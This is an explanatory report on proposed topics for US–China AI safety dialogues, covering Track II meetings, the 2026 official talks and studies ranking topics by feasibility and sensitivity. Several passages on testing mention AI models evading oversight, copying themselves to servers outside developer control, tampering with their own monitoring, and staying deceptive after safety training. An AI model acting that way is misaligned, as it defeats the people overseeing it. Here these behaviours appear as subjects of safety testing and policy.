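# US–China AI safety cooperation: the topics think tanks and unofficial dialogues propose

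## Who writes these reports, and what are they meant to influence?

American and Chinese companies build most of the world's leading artificial intelligence (AI) models, and the two governments treat each other as rivals in the technology. But some of its dangers would affect both countries. A terrorist group might use a model to help make a weapon, for example, or a system might escape its operators' control. Since 2023, think tanks, universities and groups of private experts have published lists of AI safety topics that the United States and China could discuss or work on together. "AI safety" here covers both technical research on making advanced systems safe and the rules and institutions around them. The proposals range from shared vocabularies to limits on AI development. They are written for the two governments, which for most of this period were not holding talks on the subject. In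 2026 the governments opened an official AI dialogue, and the lists became possible agendas for it.

### Official and unofficial talks

Diplomats call talks between governments Track 1. Track 2 talks are unofficial talks between private experts from different countries, who cannot commit their governments. In Track 1.5 talks, officials join the experts in an unofficial capacity.

In practice, the line between private and official is blurred. In *International AI safety dialogues*, a handbook for organisers, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) expected participants from Chinese institutions to have closer government connections than their American counterparts. The same was true of Soviet scientists at the Pugwash Conferences, the Cold War meetings on nuclear arms control that began in 1957. A Chinese expert's remarks may therefore reveal something about official thinking, but the expert may also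 not say everything they believe.

The handbook describes how to run such a meeting. The organisers look for funding that neither country regards as partisan and a fairly neutral place, such as Singapore or Switzerland. Some guests should come from third countries, so that the event looks less like a contest between two powers. Under the Chatham House rule, participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. Facilitators encourage people to analyse a problem together rather than recite positions, and they split a deadlocked group into smaller ones. Afterwards the organisers may publish a readout, a short account of what the participants concluded.

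The evidence behind this advice is thin, as Guest and colleagues acknowledged. They drew on three past cases: Pugwash, the 1975 Asilomar conference on the hazards of recombinant DNA, and a series of AI ethics workshops that began in 2019. They also used manuals on Track II diplomacy, which mostly concern violent conflict, and their own knowledge of AI governance, though they had little experience of safety dialogues.

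What is said at such a meeting can reach a government through the participants, who return to companies, universities and advisory posts. Some can act without waiting for officials. A readout also shows each country that experts in the other share a worry, which matters because a government or company may skip a precaution if it believes its rival will skip it too. Repeated meetings can produce a circle of specialists who know one another, and Guest and colleagues thought such circles had probably helped nuclear arms control. The Pugwash conferences, however, seem to have lost credibility in the United States because much of their money came from Cyrus Eaton, an industrialist whom critics saw as biased towards communism. Lyndon Johnson's administration avoided the conferences for fear of political attack.

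### The institutions

RAND is a nonprofit research organisation in California that does most of its work for US government agencies. It publishes long research reports and shorter papers in which staff argue for a position. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, specialises in defence and national security and takes money from foundations, companies and governments. Its reports typically end with recommendations to American officials. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace publishes papers and commentary, some by specialists who follow China's AI policy through Chinese-language sources.

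The Brookings Institution, also in Washington, studies all areas of public policy. Its main contribution to this subject is a Track II dialogue with the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing, which has produced a joint glossary of AI terms. A discussion at Brookings in October also addressed the official talks, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

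CISS scholars also publish under their own names. On 12 May 2026, the day before President Donald Trump's visit to Beijing began, the centre's deputy director, Xiao Qian, called a sweeping US–China framework unrealistic and proposed narrower work: exchanges on safety testing, exercises based on imagined AI emergencies, talks on terminology, and a way to communicate about AI incidents. The newsletter aisafetychina collected her view with those of other Chinese scholars in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, and noted that such writing does not represent government policy but helps shape the domestic debate. Within six months the two governments had agreed on a channel for AI incidents, and the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, expected exchanges on testing. Neither can safely be credited to Xiao, because Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai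 proposed both in the same week and American authors had similar ideas.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a University of Oxford research group, writes papers, including a comparison of American and Chinese policy documents. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, published the 2023 handbook on dialogues. CISS is the only Chinese body among these seven. Most of the lists therefore start from Western authors' views of what Beijing might accept and American views of what would be dangerous to share.

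### Recommendations, research papers and agreed texts

The weight a list of topics deserves depends partly on who had to agree to it before publication. Recommendations from a single institution reflect its own staff's view of what a government should do, and nobody in the other country need have agreed to them. A research paper explains the method behind its ranking, so readers can check it. It can show that two countries' documents express the same concern, but not that their officials would meet to discuss it. An agreed text is better evidence of common ground because people from both countries had to settle on the wording, though that wording tends to be loose and the text binds no government.

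The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) is an agreed text of this sort. It came out of a meeting in Beijing on 28–31 October 2025, which the National Committee, a New York nonprofit, convened with the China-U.S. Green Fund. The meeting was the eighth in a series, and the delegates were former officials and experts from universities, think tanks and industry. The document carries the date of the meeting but refers to a later deal over the video app TikTok, so drafting evidently continued for some time after the meeting.

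On AI safety the delegates agreed on rather more than might be expected from a meeting about the digital economy:

- The two governments should begin talks on AI safety and security, with a focus on "interoperable" evaluation. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, or of how safely it behaves. The delegates thought that compatible methods could be a realistic near-term goal, where uniform standards were not.
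- Leading AI companies and safety experts should hold a high-level dialogue on "loss of control", sheltered from the ups and downs of relations between the two countries.
- Neither country should launch cyberattacks on the other's AI data centres or critical infrastructure.
- Both should promote "red lines" for AI, through the United Nations and elsewhere, and invite countries such as Britain, Canada and Singapore to discuss extreme risks.

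They also noted that the Chinese word *anquan* covers both "safety" and "security" and does not exactly match what Americans mean by AI security, which centres on weapons of mass destruction, cyber operations and loss of control.

The delegates named no red lines or specific testing methods, and official negotiators would have to do most of their work on these points. The delegates also dealt mainly with subjects other than safety. The same document recommends narrowing controls on semiconductor exports and letting Chinese firms with leading technologies join projects in the United States, and the Chinese delegation included the executive secretary of the China Semiconductor Industry Association. An official in Washington who opposes looser chip controls may discount the safety proposals because they appear alongside these recommendations.

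The delegates wanted their unofficial (Track II) meetings to lead to Track 1.5 and then to official (Track I) talks. In the section on wireless networks, they described Track II as a source of a "technical menu" for official negotiators. They also called unofficial talks "indispensable", though as participants they had some interest in saying so.

A year later, on 10 November 2026, Bessent addressed the National Committee in New York. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the official dialogue to include an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release. The Committee's delegates had recommended a similar topic, but testing appears on many other lists too, so this is weak evidence that their text had an effect.

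### Feasibility and sensitivity

Authors weigh feasibility and sensitivity whenever they choose among topics, though they do not all use those words. Feasibility is the chance that talks on a topic lead to real progress, given the state of relations. Sensitivity is the risk that talks on it give the other side useful capabilities, secrets or advantage. A good topic has high feasibility and low sensitivity, but a topic can have one without the other.

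Guest and colleagues encouraged organisers to put technical research on alignment on the agenda. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. The topic is feasible because technical problems more often have right answers that people can look for together, and working together may make later policy talks easier. But Guest and colleagues also warned that safety discussions can spread knowledge of how to build more powerful systems. An institution that fears such leaks may not let its staff attend. If the knowledge spreads, it may speed up AI development and leave less time for precautions, or let someone reckless obtain powerful systems.

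Their remedy was to discourage technical specifics and keep discussion to conceptual questions. Without specifics, the conversation loses some of the concreteness that made the topic attractive.

Sensitivity also depends on who is judging. The delegates to the 2025 meeting listed biotechnology, healthcare and green technology among the areas for joint AI research that are not sensitive for national security, but in the same document they named biological risks as a central American security concern. Holding talks at all can also be sensitive. Former US officials argued in July 2026 that safety talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*), which could give a Chinese official a reason to say little.

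### The official talks, 2024 to 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first talks devoted to AI risk in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year the two governments agreed on the importance of keeping nuclear weapons under human control, an agreement that aisafetychina traced to the Geneva meeting. The governments then held no formal discussion of AI risks for about two years.

Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to start an intergovernmental AI dialogue at their summit in Beijing on 13–15 May 2026. The Chinese announcement gave no details of the dialogue's scope. Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, such as criminals and terrorists. Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had spoken of a "race to the top" on safety, which suggests a wider agenda.

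Bessent expected talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but the first session that China's commerce ministry announced came about four months after the summit. On 24 September a ministry spokesperson said the two sides had held a first AI dialogue during their eighth round of economic and trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The setting has some practical importance for anyone promoting a list of topics, because many of the lists deal with security and technical matters, while this session was part of a negotiation about tariffs and investment.

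Xi was in Washington for a summit that same week, from 23 to 25 September. The two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for AI incidents, meaning events in which an AI system causes, or nearly causes, serious harm. Their statements, excerpted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), were almost identical except for the name of the technology. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using the Trump administration's new term for all AI, while China's State Council wrote of an "AI Dialogue". The White House said the leaders had agreed on the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese government kept using the old one.

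Neither government treated the dialogue as a complete answer. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. On 28 September, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson welcomed further exchanges but said the United Nations should be the main channel for global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

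The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. AsiaOne reported his remarks in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If both governments hold to it, this agreement goes well beyond the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi spoke more generally, calling for closer coordination against AI safety risks and saying that AI must always remain under human control. Xinhua does not mention an agreement on military decisions, so for now only the American account supports it. Neither report describes a session of the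 AI dialogue that the governments had promised for November.

A fourth meeting of the year should follow at the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December. Trump has said that Xi will attend, according to Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (5 December 2026). AsiaOne listed the tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce as unfinished business for that meeting.

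## On which AI risks do American and Chinese policy documents already agree?

*Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 American and Chinese documents. It found that the governments and companies behind them shared several concerns, including AI systems that fail unpredictably and users who cannot tell what a system is doing. They were less aligned on the most dangerous abilities of advanced models. American companies had begun to test for these abilities, while Chinese companies knew of such testing but had not adopted it systematically.

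The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published the study as a policy paper on 20 January 2025. The same eight researchers presented an academic version, *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), at a computing conference in Athens that June.

### How the comparison worked

In April 2024, the researchers gathered government policies and companies' own governance documents, with about two Chinese texts for each American one. They read the texts in the original languages and sorted the passages into categories. Some categories were risks, such as unreliable systems, and others were approaches to governance, such as consulting a wide range of interested groups. For each category, they compared the American and Chinese passages and graded the overlap strong, moderate or weak.

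They adapted the categories from the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA), a public database of AI laws and policies that researchers at Georgetown and Purdue universities run. Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, in *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*, described a scheme of 77 codes in five groups:

- the features of an AI system that make harm more likely, such as bias;
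- the harms themselves, such as injury;
- the strategies a government uses in response, such as required testing;
- the incentives to comply, such as fines or access to public contracts;
- the sectors in which people use the system, such as transport.

Most codes have a detailed definition, and many also have keywords and sample text. For example, a rule that forbids employers to use a hiring tool without a recent bias audit would receive the code for bias. AGORA's annotators mostly coded whole documents, while Siddiqui and colleagues coded individual passages. This suits their purpose better, because two long documents can both mention "safety" without having much in common.

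Arnold and colleagues took the scheme's risk codes from a framework by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to MIT's *AI Governance Map*, the roughly 1,000 documents now in the database are mostly US federal texts in English. A concern central to Chinese regulation, such as an algorithm's influence on public opinion, does not clearly fit categories like reliability and bias. Adapting the scheme may have reduced this problem, but a comparison that starts from one country's categories will tend to reveal the other country's agreement more easily than its separate concerns.

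Siddiqui and colleagues chose their final list of topics based on both the grades and the state of relations between the two countries. They set aside topics they thought too sensitive or too closely tied to existing disputes, so a topic may be missing from their recommendations even though the documents agree on it.

### What the documents share

Siddiqui and colleagues reported strong or moderate overlap on the transparency and reliability of AI systems. Transparency means whether people can know that an algorithm is at work and roughly how it operates, and reliability means whether a system does what it should each time. On governance, they found similar agreement that many kinds of organisation should take part and that AI can itself be a tool for improving safety.

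"Dangerous capabilities" are abilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping a user carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. American and Chinese companies both recognised this problem but were at different stages of addressing it. The American companies had safety policies that defined these capabilities and committed the companies to testing for them. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites the study for this contrast.

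From these results the policy paper drew four recommendations, each for a different set of people.

| Topic | Who should discuss it |
|---|---|
| National security issues, such as tests for dangerous capabilities and keeping AI from non-state actors | The two governments, in official (Track I) talks |
| Technical standards for reliability, robustness and adversarial testing | Governments and companies, in bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization or in new ones |
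| Content provenance | International industry groups, either by admitting Chinese companies or through a separate dialogue with them |
| New approaches to safety and governance on which views may already be close | Private experts, in unofficial (Track II) talks |

Robustness is a system's ability to keep working under unusual or hostile conditions, and adversarial testing is a deliberate attempt to make a system fail. Content provenance is a record of where an image, recording or text came from, including whether AI produced it.

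Tests for dangerous capabilities come first in the table even though Chinese companies had less practice with them than American ones. That order is reasonable, because the two countries would have less to gain from meeting if they already tested in the same way. But the gap also makes the topic more sensitive, since the country with the more developed methods may worry about handing them over.

The two versions of the study differ somewhat in emphasis. The policy paper, written for people who plan diplomatic meetings, puts national security first. The abstract of the conference paper is about "responsible AI" and how the two countries' rules might fit together, and its leading examples are transparency and reliability. A good deal of the common ground concerns the ordinary quality of AI products, though someone who read only the policy paper might think it lay mainly in fears about weapons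 and terrorists.

### An example: what users are told

The rules on transparency show how far such agreement goes. On the American side, the White House published a *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* in October 2022. Its principle of "notice and explanation" is that people should know when an automated system is in use and understand how it contributes to decisions that affect them. President Joe Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 directed the Commerce Department to prepare guidance on labelling and detecting AI-generated material.

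China's government had already turned similar ideas into binding rules. Its 2022 provisions on recommendation algorithms, which choose what people see in a feed or an online shop, require companies to tell users clearly that such an algorithm is operating and to publish its basic principles. Its provisions on "deep synthesis", in force since 2023, require labels on AI-generated content.

A coder could fairly put all of these passages in one category, because both governments wanted people to know when they were dealing with AI and saw labels as part of the solution. An overlap grade above "weak" seems right.

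The grade leaves out two differences. The American blueprint was not binding and the executive order directed federal agencies, whereas the Chinese provisions impose duties directly on companies. The purposes also differ. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a paper on certifying AI systems, describes the Chinese rules as classifying services mainly by their power to shape political discourse and only secondarily by harm to individual rights. The provisions that require labels on synthetic content also require companies to verify users' real names. The American blueprint treats notice as a protection for the individual, while in China it is part of a system through which the state also supervises what individuals publish.

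Engineers from two companies can agree on a technical format for labels without agreeing on why their governments want them, but officials writing a joint statement of principles on transparency would quickly encounter that difference.

### How firm are the grades?

Assigning passages to categories and deciding whether two sets of passages overlap strongly or only moderately both take judgement. Researchers usually check such judgements by having people code the same material independently and calculating how often they agree. Siddiqui and colleagues reported no such formal measure.

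AGORA's own test gives some idea of the likely error. Arnold and colleagues gave 21 documents to two separate pairs of annotators, and each pair applied all 77 codes. Agreement between the pairs was 0.83 overall, on a scale that corrects for chance and where 1 is perfect. That is good, but scores for individual codes ranged from 0.43 to 1, so trained people with a shared codebook still disagreed fairly often about some concepts. The Oxford study also graded how strong each overlap was, a judgement that AGORA's test does not cover. The difference between a strong and a weak overlap is probably meaningful, but the difference between strong and moderate deserves less weight.

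The sample has twice as many Chinese documents as American ones, so a topic may be missing from the American documents only because there are fewer of them. For the same reason, raw counts of passages are not comparable between the countries. The documents also differ in weight, since a binding regulation is better evidence of a government's intentions than a company's statement of principles.

A more basic objection is that the same words may refer to different subjects. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) examined official texts from the United States, China and the European Union from 2023 to 2025. For each set of texts, it measured how much more often pairs of words appeared within 15 words of each other than chance would predict. A score of 0 means no association, and 1 means the two words always appear together. In the American texts, "safety" was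 most strongly associated with "robustness" (0.38) and "reliability" (0.34). In the Chinese texts, *anquan*, which means both safety and security, was most strongly associated with "stability" (0.24).

Guo and Zhang concluded that the governments regulate different things under the same name. In their view, the United States regulates a technical system that should perform well, while China regulates a service that should not disturb social order. They thought technical adjustment alone could not align such regimes.

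Their evidence is too thin to support such a broad conclusion. A single mention of a word can appear in up to 15 of these windows, and the published counts place "robustness" in exactly 15, so the processed American texts seem to have contained the word only once, right beside "safety". The result for "reliability" also appears to rest on one mention. The Chinese result has more support, though still not much, from about nine mentions of "stability", nearly all of them close to *anquan*.

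In the Oxford study, the second-closest neighbour of *anquan* ("safety" or "security") was the Chinese word for evaluation or testing (0.23). Chinese officials, like American officials, connect safety with testing, though they may worry more about social order.

The difference in aims is a serious obstacle to common rules on what a chatbot may tell the public, because the two governments want different results. It matters less for models that could help someone attack a power grid, where they want much the same result, whatever else each means by safety.

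### From agreement on paper to progress in talks

Siddiqui and colleagues described common ground as "one specific angle" from which to choose topics, and did not claim that overlap guarantees success. For *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, ChinaTalk instead asked people with experience of US–China dialogues to rate the feasibility of topics, including some from the Oxford list.

The official dialogue of 2026 is a rough test of the study's recommendations. According to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), its purpose is to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI. Bessent named two specific subjects for it, non-state actors and methods of testing, and both are in the study's first recommendation. None of the study's four recommendations includes the incident channel. Neither government has announced plans to discuss user transparency, although the American and Chinese documents agree on it.

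This is a single case, and the governments may not have had the study in mind, but the pattern makes sense. Each government can require labels or explanations for its own citizens without the other's help, so agreement on these subjects gives them little to negotiate. An AI-assisted attack by a criminal group can start in one country and do its damage in the other, so each government needs the other's cooperation. Overlap in the documents is probably most useful for risks like this. Content provenance falls between the two, since forged videos cross borders and a label is of little use if foreign software cannot read it.

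Countries that agree on a topic may still disagree about who should set the terms. According to aisafetychina, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University favoured exchanges on model testing and content provenance, as the Oxford researchers did, but said that China would not accept a passive role in assessment frameworks defined by the United States alone. Cai also wanted Global South countries to take part. An American official might also support "inclusive" governance, but mean the inclusion of companies and civil society groups. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) noted that the two governments' statements also differ on the role of the United Nations.

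Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argued that neither government has an institution that combines the skill to test models, authority over national security, knowledge of industrial policy and the ability to coordinate diplomacy. Siddiqui and colleagues could not have detected this problem by comparing policy texts, because two governments may agree in writing and still send delegations that cannot discuss the subject in detail. To address this, Sandia proposed bringing more scientists and technical experts into the unofficial and semi-official dialogues.

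### What has changed since April 2024

Much of the American side of the comparison came from Biden's executive order, which had introduced safety-testing requirements for leading AI developers. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day the policy paper was published, so part of the agreement the paper found was with an American policy that was no longer in force.

The revocation left in place the companies' own safety policies and NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risk. The Trump administration's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 still called for the government to test frontier models for national security risks, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. But it also called for NIST to remove references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from its framework, and for American diplomats to counter Chinese influence in international bodies. Repeating the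 study with these texts would probably still show overlap on dangerous capabilities, but I would expect weaker grades for bias and international governance.

The Chinese side has moved towards American practice on the gravest risks. The *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a Chinese standards committee issued in September 2024 and revised a year later, covers help with weapons and loss of human control. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* cites an observation that risk evaluations at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a leading Chinese research institute, had become more similar to American and British ones. That would narrow the gap in testing that Siddiqui and colleagues found. But the paper also discusses how China could extend its existing rules to require tests for dangerous capabilities, which suggests that these tests were still largely voluntary in late 2025.

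American and Chinese documents may now overlap more on transparency, but only because of changes on the Chinese side. Since September 2025, Chinese rules have required AI-generated content to carry a visible label and a hidden one in the file's data. The two governments have probably moved further apart on international governance. In July 2025, the Chinese government published a global action plan for AI and proposed a new world organisation for AI cooperation, within days of the American plan to resist Chinese influence in such bodies.

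A new comparison would also have to include the American executive order and memorandum on AI security of June 2026, which Tsinghua CISS has highlighted, and the two governments' statements of September 2026. Those statements are stronger evidence than any pair of separately written policies, because officials from both countries had to settle what they would announce. A search for "artificial intelligence" might miss some of the American material, now that the Trump administration calls the technology "super intelligence". AGORA already instructs its screeners to judge a document by the technology it covers, whether or not the usual name appears.

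## Which topics can rivals discuss without giving away sensitive knowledge?

Three Western analyses from 2024 and 2025 agree that the safest subjects are rules, procedures and research that is already public, and that the riskiest include the techniques testers use to draw dangerous abilities out of a model. They disagree about the subjects in between, especially tests of models. These differences reflect a dispute over whether the United States gains anything by keeping safety knowledge from China.

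*Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024), a brief for IAPS, sorts subjects for unofficial meetings. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) covers all kinds of technical cooperation, from academic papers to joint work by government institutes. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) is a short commentary for American policymakers.

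All three come from a small group of connected people. Siddiqui, who also led the Oxford comparison of policy documents, contributed ideas to the IAPS brief. Two of the 2025 paper's 22 authors are from RAND and one is from IAPS, and none listed a Chinese institution. Agreement among the three sources therefore counts for less than three independent judgements would.

### What a conversation can give away

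Guest and Williams were concerned with two dangers, proliferation and unintended capabilities disclosure. Proliferation is the spread of knowledge about how to build AI systems with greater offensive or dual-use capabilities (those useful for both civilian and military purposes, or for both good and harmful ones). An engineer who explains an unpublished training technique contributes to it. Unintended capabilities disclosure means revealing, against a government's wishes, how capable a country's systems already are. An engineer who lets slip that a new model can break into well-defended networks does this, even without explaining how to build the model.

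A rival can use that second kind of information in several ways. If it learns that a country has strong AI cyber defences, it may invest in better attacks or in strategies that do not depend on hacking. If it learns that the AI in a power grid is fragile, it knows where to attack. It may also act more boldly when it is less uncertain about an opponent's military systems.

Governments sometimes reveal capabilities on purpose to calm a rivalry, so disclosure is not always harmful. It is also unclear whether leaks speed up a race to build AI. Guest and Williams cited one formal model in which more information about rivals made a race more dangerous, and a later one in which this happened only when a small lead greatly improved the chance of winning. They thought national security was the stronger reason to worry about disclosure.

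Bucknall and colleagues named four risks:

- **Advancing the global frontier.** Safety research may, as a side effect, make the world's best AI systems more capable, including in harmful ways.
- **Helping a rival more than oneself.** The country in the lead may lose some of its advantage, either through the results of the research or through the knowledge and resources it provides for the work.
- **Exposing other sensitive information.** To estimate the damage an AI cyberattack could do to a country's infrastructure, for example, researchers may need to know in detail how that infrastructure works.
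- **Giving a partner the opportunity to do harm.** A partner might hide a backdoor, a secret means of access or control, in software the two countries build together, or misuse computers they share.

Guest and Williams treated the first two risks together, as forms of proliferation. A discovery that helps everyone equally doesn't change the balance between the countries, but it may still make the world more dangerous. The fourth risk arises mainly when people build something together, so a brief about conversations could leave it out. None of the four is specifically about revealing how good one's own models are, though the third could be stretched to cover it.

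### Safer and riskier topics for unofficial meetings

Guest and Williams grouped their topics under seven themes. They considered only what sensitive knowledge discussing the topics might reveal, not other risks of meeting, such as espionage against attendees.

| Theme | Safer topics | Riskier topics |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' own practices | Lessons from risk assessments, dangerous-capability tests, outside audits, red teaming (adversarial testing) and restrictions after release; practices that foreign experts may not know; overall frameworks such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | News that a developer has adopted or stepped up a safeguard; details of how it audits its models |
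| National regulation | Lessons from each country's rules; which risks a country can handle alone | Which risks regulators should address most urgently; what a government intends to do with AI |
| International governance | Which risks need international action; which institutions or agreements to create or adapt; "red lines" that no developer should cross | Evidence from unreleased models about which abilities are likely to emerge |
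| Keeping dangerous AI from third countries | Some protective measures, such as norms on what researchers publish; joint bodies like those that limit the spread of nuclear weapons; ways to share AI's benefits safely | Details that would help someone get round a defence, such as how a company protects its model files |
| How disasters could happen | Possible routes to catastrophic accidents or misuse; the implications of recent published research | Problems seen in unreleased systems; which routes worry participants most |
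| Technical safety methods | Multi-agent safety, power aversion and anomaly detection | Methods that also make models more capable, such as better ways to use human feedback in training |
| Tests of models | Standards for rigorous testing; technical details of tests for "evasive" capabilities | Technical details of tests for "offensive" capabilities |

Most rows distinguish between public and secret information about the same subject. Participants can safely discuss a published experiment in which deceptive language models stayed deceptive after standard safety training, but the risk rises if someone adds that their company's unreleased model behaves the same way. Guest and Williams acknowledged, though, that such unpublished findings may be what makes a meeting productive.

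Banning delegates from sharing secrets would not solve the whole problem, because their choice of topics also reveals information. If delegates from one country keep returning to AI-designed bioweapons, others may conclude, rightly or wrongly, that its models have become better at biology. A company that begins testing for an ability presumably thinks its model might have it. Guest and Williams therefore put the ranking of urgent risks among the riskier topics, even though deciding what to worry about first is much of the purpose of a safety dialogue.

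Multi-agent safety, power aversion and anomaly detection were chosen because each seemed unlikely to make a model more useful. Multi-agent safety aims to prevent harm from interactions between AI systems, like the harm simple trading algorithms caused in the "flash crash" of 2010. Rivals have a particular reason to work on it together, because a failure may involve systems with different owners, none of whom could have prevented it alone. Power aversion would discourage a system from acquiring money or influence that nobody told it to seek, and might make it less capable. Anomaly detection flags unusual behaviour. The details of any of these methods may still reveal something about the system it was designed for.

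Filters that block harmful requests also add little to a model's usefulness, but the two countries disagree about what is harmful. The Chinese government requires generative AI services to uphold core socialist values, so an American filter might help it censor more effectively.

The entries on testing depend on the distinction between offensive and evasive capabilities. Offensive capabilities help someone attack, for example by supplying knowledge about bioweapons. Evasive capabilities would help a model escape human oversight, for example by copying itself to a server its developer does not control. Experts often test for either kind by trying to bring it out through careful prompting or extra training, so a good test partly shows how to produce the capability. Guest and Williams reasoned that a rival who learned how to bring out offensive capabilities could use them against the United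 States, but would have much less use for a model that nobody could control.

They also saw a weakness in this argument. METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, had studied whether AI systems could copy themselves and keep operating without help, and its methods might be useful to anyone building AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own.

The weakness matters more now than in 2024. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) described a sharp rise in the use of agents during 2025, so companies now sell an ability close to one that testers studied as a danger. But they also called behaviour that undermines human control a major practical challenge for safety testing, which makes sharing tests for it more valuable. The distinction probably still works for narrow tests, such as whether a model tampers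 with its own monitoring, but less well for general tests of autonomy.

Guest and Williams expected that talks on keeping dangerous AI from third countries would reduce proliferation overall, but they were unsure how much Beijing would want such talks. China belongs to the main nuclear non-proliferation agreements, and its government has worried about criminals and terrorists using AI. But its Global AI Governance Initiative says all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI.

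### Joint technical work

Bucknall and colleagues rated four areas of technical work against their four risks.

| Area | Advances the frontier | Helps a rival more | Exposes other information | Allows harmful action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols and best practices | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
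| Evaluation methods | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification is a relatively safe topic because it only confirms or refutes what a party has already declared. A verifier checks a developer's statement that it trained a model on a particular dataset, whereas an evaluator might try to discover what data the developer used. The countries can also agree in advance on what to check. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, members could fly over one another's territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution.

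Verification can still go wrong. An inspector who visits a data centre to count chips may also see how its owner protects it, and a partner who helps design a checking system might include a way to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggested developing such systems in public and paying people who find flaws. They also saw a reason to work together early, since each country is more likely to trust a mechanism it helped to design.

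Protocols are written procedures and standards, such as a company's risk management framework, a common definition of an AI incident, or general standards for protecting model weights (the numbers that encode what a model has learned). Bucknall and colleagues also counted joint reviews of research as protocols, and noted that 30 countries, including the United States and China, had taken part in an international report on the safety of advanced AI. Protocols get the lowest rating on every risk because they mostly record what the participants already know.

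A protocol that transfers no knowledge cannot teach anyone anything new, so its value has to come from the agreement itself. Governments and companies can also manipulate standards to their own advantage. Bucknall and colleagues considered such misuse the exception, but gave the example of telecommunications standards that Chinese organisations had promoted and benefited from.

Infrastructure includes shared computers and testing software. A chip cluster that two countries buy for safety research could also train a dangerous model, although sharing the cluster would make such training harder to hide. Testing software is less of a concern, and government safety institutes have already used British and Singaporean tools in a joint exercise.

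The main worry about evaluations is that some tests contain expert knowledge. A serious test of whether a model can help make a chemical weapon, for example, draws on knowledge of chemical weapons. Tests for bias or false statements do not have this problem, nor does basic research into what makes a test reliable. Bucknall and colleagues said that countries need not avoid cooperating on evaluations or infrastructure, but that it would be harder.

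The ratings are judgements, which Bucknall and colleagues call preliminary. They give no rule for telling "minimal" from "moderate", and each row covers very different projects. Verification, for example, includes both labels for AI-generated pictures and inspections of data centres, which security officials would not regard as equally sensitive. The researchers also did not compare the benefits of the four areas, so the table cannot show where cooperation is most worthwhile. They rated no area above "moderate" for any risk, which is perhaps the most encouraging result for anyone planning talks.

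### The nuclear lock precedent

In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. It did so because an accidental or rogue Soviet launch could have killed Americans. RAND used the case to argue that the United States may again want to protect itself by making a competitor safer.

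The political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied this case alongside others in which American officials considered helping Russia, China and Pakistan. Simple technology and trust between the countries seem to have mattered. The Americans could explain early locks without revealing much about their weapons. More complex safety technology required closer technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, according to the summary of Ding's work in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025).

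The second was earlier contact. American and Soviet experts had dealt with each other before, and RAND thought the lack of such contact had impeded cooperation with China and Pakistan, even though circumstances otherwise tended to favour sharing. It concluded that American experts should get to know their Chinese counterparts now, even if they only attend the same meetings and restate points of agreement. This is plausible, but a few cases cannot show that contact caused the sharing, because governments already willing to cooperate may have met more often.

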